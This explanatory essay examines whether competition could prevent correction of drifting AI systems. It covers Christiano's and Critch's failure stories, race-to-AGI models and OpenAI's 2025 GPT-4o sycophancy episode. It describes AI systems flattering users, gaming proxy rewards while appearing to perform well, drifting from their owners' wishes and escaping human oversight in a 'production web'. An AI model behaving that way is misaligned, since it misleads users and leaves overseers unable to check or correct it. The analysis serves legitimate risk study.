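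One reader asked whether people could keep up by uploading their brains or making themselves more intelligent. Christiano thought this would help less than it seems. If growth runs away in 2045 and the catastrophe would otherwise come in 2040, smarter people can't delay it by many calendar years. That limit applies to people who can't change the pace of growth, but a lone actor could change it.

Another reader suggested that AI negotiators could broker an international agreement to stop development during the middle period, when people are frightened. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid this particular failure. States that kept such an agreement would together count as a lone actor. So the story gives some support to the argument about competition, but only if the agreement comes early enough.

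### Whether AI could repair the damage

The time needed to develop a remedy may not be fixed, because AI systems could help. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, argued that a long, slow decline is unstable. He thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI, and would together largely reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users to get more clicks. But if people had already lost the power to reverse things, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could also imagine a patchwork in which AI systems take over some countries while others stay under human control.

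If he is right, the second premise is easier to satisfy than Christiano's story suggests, because people would only have to notice drift once, early on, and could then get help with the rest. The commenter SoerenMind replied that fairly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions that people could check, but people who could check solutions that well could probably supervise the systems fairly easily anyway.

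This reply seems a little too strong, because people can sometimes check a method of supervision that they couldn't carry out themselves. Suppose an AI system designs a new audit for the insurer. The managers could plant 500 underpaid claims among 10,000 files and count how many the audit finds, even if none of the managers could do the audit. But they can plant only the kinds of underpayment they have thought of.

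Shulman's reply also assumes that people would want to use the better tools. Facebook's owners made money from the clicks, so knowing how to reverse the manipulation wouldn't have been enough. Christiano didn't expect AI assistance to fail, and his median outcome was that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. But in the 2021 story, people train their systems with the kind of methods Shulman had in mind, or better ones, and the methods aren't good enough.

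People might also try to live with faulty objectives indefinitely, which one participant in the debate between Christiano and Critch called "Safety via Constant Vigilance". The systems honestly pursue a flawed measure of profit or approval, and people keep them in check with monitoring, strong institutions and limits on competition. As this participant read them, Christiano thought fixing the objective was basically always easier, while Critch thought better oversight was sometimes more realistic. The participant took the 2021 story as a counterexample to the idea that vigilance can last, because in the story it works for a little while and then fails catastrophically.

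But those people also let the economy outgrow their ability to watch it. If the economy doubles every year and the number of competent inspectors grows by 2% a year, each inspector has about 840 times as much to inspect after ten years. A lone actor could limit growth to the rate at which it can train inspectors or build inspection tools that people understand. It might then stay vigilant for a long time. Rivals would have to agree on such a limit, and the checks themselves might cost them too much, which was part of Christiano and Critch's disagreement.

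### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to notice and correct a small case of drift in a real product. After an update, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described what happened in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

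OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

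The tests before release gave little warning. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm from malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

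Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

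The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would probably do well on such a test. The insurer's managers would make the same mistake if they checked their agents' fairness by rechecking the 30-day score.

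OpenAI acted quickly once it recognised the problem. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people a week used ChatGPT.

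Neither report mentions competitors or a rush to release. Rivalry may still have played a part, since a company has little reason to disclose it. But OpenAI's explanation, that it trusted the wrong evidence, could apply equally to a company without rivals. Such a company could have spent another month finding out what was bothering the testers, but only if it had taken them seriously.

The episode is good evidence that people can notice drift in time when conditions are favourable. Anyone could recognise the flattery by reading a few replies, users complained, and OpenAI still had the old model. A slower harm, such as users' growing dependence on ChatGPT for decisions they used to make themselves, might have gone unnoticed in the same trial and weekend of monitoring. It would also have been harder to undo, because restoring the old model wouldn't reverse users' habits.

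OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This plan resembles the early repairs in Christiano's story, where the systems learn that things must still look good next year. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch flattery that users come to regret, but not flattery they keep enjoying.

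The testers' unease came from conversations they could read themselves, but such direct checks cover less of what AI systems do as the systems carry out longer tasks on their own. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had anticipated.

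## How rivalry can make correction unaffordable

The fifth premise is that even if people notice the drift in time and know how to correct it, firms with rivals can't do so without losing their position. In its strongest form, this doesn't depend on greed or ignorance. Every firm might understand the fault and want the whole industry to correct it, but each would still leave it alone because a firm that corrected it by itself would shrink until its good conduct hardly mattered.

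### A game between two firms

In a simple example, two insurers each earn 100 a year and use the same faulty score. Correcting the score costs a firm 10. Each firm that doesn't correct its score reduces both firms' earnings by 15, because stories about low settlements put people off buying insurance from anyone. If only one firm corrects its score, the other undercuts it and takes an amount k of its earnings, where k is the shift in market share measured in earnings.

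A firm that corrects alone earns 100 − 10 − 15 − k, or 75 − k, and its rival earns 100 − 15 + k, or 85 + k. If both correct, each earns 90. If neither does, each bears the damage from both scores and earns 70.

| The firm | Its rival | Firm earns if k = 30 | If k = 5 | If k = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects | Corrects | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Doesn't correct | Corrects | 115 | 90 | 65 |
| Corrects | Doesn't correct | 45 | 70 | 95 |
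| Doesn't correct | Doesn't correct | 70 | 70 | 70 |

When k is 30, a firm earns more by leaving its score uncorrected, whatever its rival does. It earns 115 instead of 90 if the rival corrects, and 70 instead of 45 if the rival doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma: neither firm corrects, and both earn 70 instead of the 90 they would earn if both corrected. Both would sign an enforceable agreement to correct, but a promise they can't enforce would do little, because either firm would gain 25 by breaking it.

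Now suppose one owner buys both firms. Their combined total is 180 if both correct, 160 if one does and 140 if neither does, so the owner corrects both. The costs and the damage are the same as before, but k cancels out because it only moves money between the owner's two firms.

For a firm with a rival, the gain from correcting is 15 − 10 − k, or 5 − k. When k is below 5, both firms therefore correct without any agreement, and when it is above 5, neither does. If customers leave the uncorrected firm, as they do in some markets that reward quality, k is negative and competition pushes firms towards correction. At k = −20, a firm that corrects alone earns 95 and its rival earns 65.

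The merged owner gains 15 + 15 − 10, or 20, from correcting each firm. At k = 30, a competing firm's gain is −25, which is 45 lower. The share shift accounts for 30 of this difference, and the other 15 is damage to the rival, which a competing firm ignores. Ignoring that damage can be enough to prevent correction even without a share shift. If correction cost 20 and k were zero, the merged owner would still correct because each correction would save it 30, but a competing firm would not because it would save only 15.

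The merged owner corrects only because the damage falls on the firms. If low settlements hurt only claimants, correcting both scores would save the owner nothing and leave it 20 worse off.

"Unaffordable" may also be too strong a word for a firm that corrects alone, since it still earns 45. But if each insurer needs 60 a year to pay its debts, correcting alone really is unaffordable, because the firm eventually fails, while two uncorrected firms survive on 70 each. The example leaves open whether real corrections cost anything near a tenth of a firm's earnings.

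### Selection without calculation

The firms in this game work out their best move. But Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict what kinds of firm will prevail even if nobody in the industry calculates anything, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended. If thousands of travellers left Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road had petrol stations, an economist who knew which road it was could predict where the traffic would be once the tanks ran dry.

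Some insurers might correct their scores because their founders are decent people, and others might never get round to it. If insurers that correct their scores can't survive, the industry will eventually consist of those that never did. Someone who interviewed their managers might find no bad intentions. Alchian makes a similar point about wages. Even if every employer says that higher wages didn't change how many people the firm employs, the average firm may come to use less labour, because the firms that already used less were more likely to survive.

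Imitation speeds this up, because managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, including a faulty score.

But under Alchian's criterion, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, and it has to beat only the competitors it actually has. He compares this to a race, where the award goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm that corrects a wrong target is therefore safe as long as its margin covers the cost and no competitor has tried the cheaper way and expanded. In an AI-run economy, some firm will probably try it soon, because agents can test thousands of ways to handle a claim in the time a board of directors takes to discuss one.

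Two thought experiments in *Studies On Slack* show that selection can remove a trait even when its disadvantage is slight. On one imaginary planet, a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once an eon. A shield protects an animal completely but raises its food needs by 1%. Between flares, unshielded animals outbreed the rest until only a few shielded mutants remain, and the next flare kills nearly everything. If shielded animals have 1% fewer offspring, their share of the population falls from 99% to half after about 460 generations and to under half a percent after 1,000. Firms that copied each other's practices every week would complete 460 rounds of copying in about nine years.

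On the other planet, no animal has eyes. An eye needs three parts, which have to evolve in order, and each part raises an animal's food needs by 1%. One or two parts are useless, but an animal with all three would outcompete everything around it. When competition is intense, an animal with only the first part dies before its descendants can evolve the others, though under weaker competition it may survive by luck for long enough. Alchian similarly compared firms that learn by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound because it might have to go down first.

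Better measurement at the insurer could be like the alien eye. The insurer might have to hire outside adjusters, collect their figures for three years and then retrain its agents, with customers noticing an improvement only at the end. A price war in the first year would then stop the project, even though the finished system would have won the market. The essay notes that scientists think each step towards the eye on Earth was useful by itself. A correction whose early stages also pay for themselves could survive hard competition.

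The shield is a harsher case than the two-firm game in one respect. In the game, part of the benefit of correcting goes to the rival. A shielded animal keeps the whole benefit, but selection still removes shields because the benefit comes too rarely. A firm with foresight can do better than an animal because it can see the flare coming. It can also borrow, which has no equivalent in evolution. In Alexander's example, investors give an inventor $10 million and ten years to work on fusion power in return for a share of the later profits.

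This considerably weakens the argument from selection. If a firm would eventually profit from correcting itself, patient investors have a reason to give it the slack it needs. They have much less reason when the benefit goes to competitors or claimants, or when a rival could copy the finished system in a month, so the fifth premise is strongest in those cases.

### Rules that protect slack

On the planet with the flares, an "Evolution Czar" could order every animal to grow a shield. The Czar is a lone actor in the sense used here, but Alexander doesn't think a group always needs one. He argues that groups can also compete with each other, and that this competition can produce rules that limit competition inside each group.

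The human body is his main example. A cell that divides as fast as it can will outgrow its neighbours and cause cancer. But bodies compete too, and a body whose cells behave like this dies. Over many generations, evolution has produced shared rules for cells and ways to enforce them, such as programmes that make a suspect cell destroy itself and an immune system that kills cancer cells. Foxes that breed too fast run out of rabbits, but no such rules govern all foxes, so restraint by one fox just leaves more rabbits for the others.

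Rules of this kind can protect slack as well as cooperation. A researcher who faces a review every year will write fashionable papers and won't start on a ten-year problem. Universities compete to be famous for excellent research, so they have a reason to offer tenure if it leads to better work. Alexander says only that this might happen, since politics and resistance to change can get in the way.

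For insurers, the groups could be countries. A country might require insurers to use outside adjusters and punish any that didn't. Each insurer could then correct its targets without fear of being undercut at home. Other countries would copy the rule, but only if it made the country better off in a way its government could see, such as foreign customers coming to trust its insurers. A rule that helped claimants but slowed the economy would do badly in competition between countries.

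A strategy game in the essay illustrates this limit. Rome and China are neighbours, and the Aztecs and Incas live across the ocean. If Rome and China fight throughout the Stone Age, the peoples across the ocean will use the time to build and will later conquer them both. These outside rivals give Rome and China a reason to agree to peace, because peace makes both of them stronger. When a correction makes a group weaker, outside rivals make agreement harder, as in Christiano's story, where a state that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant.

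Selection between groups also needs several groups, some of which survive their mistakes. Other countries can learn from the drift if it damages one country's insurers, but if every country trades in one AI-run economy and it fails, there may be no group left to copy.

### Races for a single prize

Economists and philosophers have modeled the rivalry between developers racing to build a powerful AI system. In these models, unlike in an insurance market, one winner takes most or all of the prize, but they represent the fifth premise in more detail than a two-by-two table can.

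*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest model, in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

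Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team wins with probability 1/n and then runs an extra risk of ε. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which gives

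s = µ / (en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because skill then matters more in the race and skimping on precautions matters less.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, all teams know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
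|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1, so it accepts a 90% chance of disaster to stay ahead. It would have taken more care if it hadn't known how close its rival was. The race is always safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and e are both low.

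Adding teams usually increases the danger too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing a safety level. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk rises.

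In their model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe loses every firm 50, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Winning is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50, or −5. A firm that drops out can expect −35 if a rival wins, so it prefers winning to losing, even though it would rather nobody built AGI.

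Giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few rivals, a firm spends enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk.

The models differ on the effect of each additional rival. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn also co-developed the 2026 model, so the difference probably reflects how the models are set up rather than a disagreement about the world. The step from one actor to two matters most for the five-premise argument, and that step doesn't reduce the danger in any of these models.

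Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the two effects from the two-firm game. Each laboratory in the model wants to beat its rivals to a prize and counts only its own part of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates for everyone. In the main calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

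The contest for the prize accounts for most of the gap in catastrophe risk. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, but its share is smaller if the ignored risk is removed first. Its average share over the two orders is 65%, which falls to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that racing laboratories would go that fast. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race. No strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months.

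Gan also finds that if all laboratories published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. This is compatible with the danger Armstrong and colleagues find in knowledge, because their teams learn how close their rivals are, while Gan's laboratories receive the discoveries themselves.

### When rivals would rather stop together

In the two-firm game at k = 30, a firm prefers not to correct even if it knows its rival will. A small change to the damage can remove this incentive. Suppose one uncorrected firm is enough to ruin the industry's reputation, so each firm loses 30 whether one score or both are faulty. Each firm still earns 90 if both correct and 70 if neither does. If k is 15 and only one firm corrects, the firm that doesn't earns 100 − 30 + 15 = 85, which is less than the 90 it would earn by correcting, and the firm that does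 earns 45.

Each firm now wants to correct if and only if the other does. They can get stuck at 70, but only because neither trusts the other to correct, so a credible assurance would move them to 90.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this kind between two firms. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped for good. A firm gains from another step as long as the percentage rise in its profits exceeds the added risk. It continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

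If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going on alone, the race always ends at or before a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and will also find it best to stop. Even so, the firms go as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops gains nothing until the other notices. Fast enough detection ends the race, though each firm would still prefer to stop second. Firms also race until disaster in every equilibrium if each thinks the other is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, even if both would have been willing to stop.

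Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, come closest to the merged-owner comparison. They compare the choices of two competing firms with the choice that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Each firm can release its AI product now or test it for one period first, and a firm that releases first keeps more than half the market later.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that both products share a dangerous fault, which testing would certainly find. A safe product earns 1 a period from the whole market, and a faulty one costs 4.5 before it is withdrawn. Releasing now has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 in the first period, so a joint owner would wait. With equal weight on both periods, the rivals' expected payoffs are as follows.

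| The firm | Its rival | If the first mover keeps 80% | If it keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Releases | Waits | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Waits | Releases | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Releases | Releases | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At 80%, both firms release early, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. The paper attributes early release in such cases to a fear of missing out. At 55%, both would wait.

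Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. If testing is poor and the products are likely to share their faults, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens, even when a single owner of both firms might have released both products.

### What caution costs in these models

All these results depend on what a careful actor has to give up, and the models make quite different assumptions about it.

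| Model | What caution costs an actor with rivals | What it costs without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm game | 10, plus k if the rival doesn't correct | 10 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | One point of race score per point of safety | Nothing |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed, and so a chance of the prize | Later arrival |
| Choi and colleagues, with perfect tests | A share of the later market | Nothing |
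| Fudenberg and Koh | Profit growth, and ground lost to a rival that continues | Profit growth |
| Gan | Later profits, and worse odds of the prize | Later profits, discounted at 0.25% a month |

A single team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues would choose complete safety because it gains nothing by choosing less. Its caution follows from the model's assumption that, without rivals, caution requires no sacrifice. The model can therefore show how rivalry destroys caution, but it can't show that a real monopolist would be cautious if that meant giving something up.

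Correction also becomes harder when an actor loses more ground for each unit of caution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the parameter µ controls this loss. A three-month safety review rarely changes who wins if the best team is typically two years ahead, but it almost always does if the leaders are two weeks apart. An insurer's situation is usually milder than either of these, because it can lose a few customers this year and win them back later.

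## Whether correction costs enough for rivals to matter

The models of rivalry assume that caution costs something, but they don't measure how much. If a firm could correct its target for a thousandth of its income, rivalry would rarely stop it. Critch, Christiano and Shulman debated the size of this cost in 2021, in the comments under a post by Critch. None of them doubted that badly aligned systems could do great harm in a competitive economy, but they disagreed about whether firms with well-aligned systems would still have to give up much to stay in business.

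### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how an economy of competing automated firms could drive humanity extinct without any one firm or system being the main cause. In this scenario, technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff, and it soon replaces some chief executives. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with each other. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms.

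Each firm in the web roughly maximises production in its industry, or more precisely, pursues whatever its software learned when developers tuned it for productive business practices at the start of the boom. People enjoy an abundance of cheap goods. Regulators lose track of the firms, which have stopped using banks because banks are too slow. Antitrust law doesn't help, because lawyers can't show that consumers have suffered. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

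Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and those countries' economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is always the same, because competition rewards the faster process whoever introduces it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will rejoin the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than just one member.

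The story alone is a poor test of the five-premise argument. For much of the story, the boards don't know whether anything is wrong, so ignorance could explain their inaction just as well as competition does. In the comments, Critch described a mechanism in which the boards know what they are giving up.

### Check-ins with an automated chief executive

Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't simply discuss the situation with its board. Critch replied that at first it does. The board regularly checks in with its automated chief executive, and its feedback keeps the system closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the firm down, so the board increasingly tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach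 an agreement, partly because antitrust law discourages such deals.

This is the same prisoner's dilemma the two insurers faced, but over speed instead of price. It also suggests why the cost of correction might rise. Suppose a board takes 48 hours to review a deal. The table shows how long the firm's average deal takes compared with how long it would take without reviews.

| The board reviews | If the system needs 2 hours per deal | If it needs 12 minutes |
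|---|---|---|
| Every deal | 25 times as long | 241 times as long |
| One deal in 50 | 1.5 times | 5.8 times |
| One deal in 1,000 | 1.02 times | 1.24 times |

The board works at the same speed in both columns, so its reviews become more expensive only because everything else gets faster. A delay doesn't necessarily reduce growth, since the firm can negotiate other deals while it waits, and the board could review some deals after signing. But a review after signing can't prevent a bad deal, and undoing one may be costly.

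Critch also thought that firms treat reliability as a threshold to pass rather than something to maximise. He expected them, by default, to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to maintain or increase its owner's competitive advantage. A world economy in which humans survive would need more reliability than that. An insurer's agents could meet the lower standard by settling claims cheaply and never losing a file. An insurer that aimed for the higher standard would bear the extra cost itself, while much of the benefit would go to others.

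Critch described this threshold in answer to an objection. He had earlier written that it was roughly correct to treat reliability as the only factor in decisions to deploy a technology. Christiano thought the story contradicted this, because people in it adopt less reliably aligned systems for their capabilities, and the owners eventually receive no profits. After Critch's answer, Christiano left readers to think the matter through. Elsewhere in the exchange, Christiano wrote that people would be reasonably happy with systems that seemed to do a good job and passed the best audits humans could follow, so commercial incentives might not lead to safe systems. On this view, owners deploy a system when it appears to benefit them, and they use that appearance as a proxy for whether it does.

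### A bad system or a bad market

Christiano mainly objected that the automated chief executive in Critch's example is already misaligned. A system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting from what the owner wants is a standard example of misalignment. So is a system that takes its owner's property and returns it only if the owner checks every day. A firm with an aligned system would automate just as fully, join the same web and produce just as efficiently, and its shareholders could then decide what to do with the proceeds. Larsen later argued similarly in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that AI systems aligned with particular people would compete on their behalf and hand them the surplus, even if nobody coordinated.

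Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that it is dangerous to treat "almost 1" as 1. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses multiplied, practically nothing would be left. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he thought the systems in the story were far from 1, because they had identified options that were much better for their owners and didn't take them. Small losses also don't have to multiply. If a system reports its mistakes, its owners can reverse the worst ones before the next decision builds on them.

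This disagreement affects what kind of burden a firm faces. If the fault lies in the system, the remedy is to build one that doesn't need constant checking. Firms would pay for that research mostly once and could copy each other's results. If even a good system needs regular check-ins, they will keep slowing every firm's decisions.

One reader suspected that the two men had different check-ins in mind. If a single team could do one in a couple of days, the system would be only slightly misaligned at the start, as Critch assumed. If it took a large part of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description would fit better. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch might expect them to stay fairly easy but become unaffordable anyway.

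Even a system loyal to a firm's owners may pursue the wrong target. Another reader pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also hold. The share price is a proxy for what shareholders want, so a system could raise it while harming them, and people who own no shares have even less protection.

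### What a slower grower loses

Christiano's other objection was that protecting human values costs very little. People who spend some of their income on good lives have less to invest than people who care only about power, so their share of the economy shrinks, but slowly. In his example, the average saver in an automated economy invests 99% of income and one saver invests only 95%. He estimated that this saver's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

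The loss is smaller if growth is proportional to saving. Let G be the factor by which the economy grows, and let c be the fraction by which caution lowers one actor's growth rate. If the actor is small compared with the whole economy, it grows by a factor of G¹⁻ᶜ, so

share kept = G¹⁻ᶜ / G = G⁻ᶜ.

For Christiano's saver, c = 1 − 95/99, or about 0.04, and 10,000 to the power of −0.04 is about 0.69, so the saver keeps about 69% of the original share. Either figure supports Christiano's point, because the saver is by then thousands of times richer than at the start. A correction that cut growth by a fifth would leave only 16% of the original share.

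| Reduction in growth rate | Share kept after 10-fold growth | After 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 4% (Christiano's saver) | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 10% | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 20% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

The loss depends on how much the economy grows, not on how long that takes. An economy that grows 3% a year needs about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold, but one that doubles every year needs only about 13. An actor in the faster economy would have far less time to notice the decline and respond. But Christiano noted that taxes usually move more wealth than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax places might gradually win out, but he thought this would happen even more slowly, and that wars typically redistribute wealth much faster.

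He also cited an earlier argument by Shulman that the disadvantage could be almost zero. If one civilisation wants to fill space with happy people and another only wants to spread, the first can spread about as fast as the second until it reaches the last galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives. Carrying the instructions for this might slow its probes by a trillionth. The argument depends on the territory being limited, because with endless room even a tiny lasting disadvantage would eventually be decisive. In the formula too, if c is above zero and growth never stops, the share that is kept falls towards zero.

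A firm can postpone spending on people in this way, but it can't safely postpone finding out what its AI systems are aiming at. In Christiano's own story of drift, that delay makes correction impossible. He also explicitly said that the cost would be negligible unless aligning an individual system with its user turned out to be hard. The savings example therefore covers only the cost of sharing the proceeds with people once the systems work properly, not the cost of making them work properly, which is the correction cost that the five-premise argument is about.

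An economy may lose 4% of its growth to making corrections work, or 20%, or almost none. Figures for inputs don't settle the question, because they don't measure lost growth. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead, for example, is a share of compute.

### When a firm can't shrink slowly

The formula also assumes that an actor can lose its share gradually. That assumption fits a pension fund or a large country with secure property, but many firms must meet some threshold this year or fail.

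Suppose a builder gets 60% of its revenue from one contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. If safety reviews add 1% to its price and a rival skips them, the builder may lose the contract and most of its revenue. Or suppose the builder has to refinance a loan, and the lender requires income of at least twice the interest. If the builder's income is 2.01 times the interest, a correction that costs 1% of income lowers the ratio to 1.99, and the lender refuses.

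Even a modest rise in the risk of such failures adds up. If correction raises a firm's chance of failing from 2% to 5% a year, 36% of the firms that correct will survive 20 years, compared with 67% of those that don't. Patient lenders, long contracts and customers who switch only occasionally, as policyholders often do, would make the gradual measure more accurate.

Early losses matter more still if growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) compares two kinds of growth. If two countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change, so a country that loses 10% of its output once stays 10% behind. But if a larger economy also grows faster, a small lead widens. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

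Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Take two countries that would both start at 1, with k = 0.1 per year, and suppose that one gives up 10% of its output at the start to correct its systems.

| Years | Output without the correction | Output with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 |

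In this model, a single modest cost grows into an overwhelming disadvantage within ten years, but the countries don't trade or copy each other's technology. In reality, a country that falls behind can usually copy what the leader had to discover. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its argument, and tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a well-coordinated effort to stop such copying. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth as much as the model assumes. The equation also fits rival blocs better than rival firms, which usually buy from the same suppliers and can hire each other's staff.

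### Where a ruthless actor's advantage comes from

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He was more worried about an early period in which actors who care only about power quickly overtake the rest. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficient business first emerges in one of them, but the change is too subtle for either culture's leaders to regulate. The subculture makes the first culture more productive, until the second feels threatened and allows a similar subculture to grow. Each step gives only a small advantage, but Critch thought the combined advantage would not be small.

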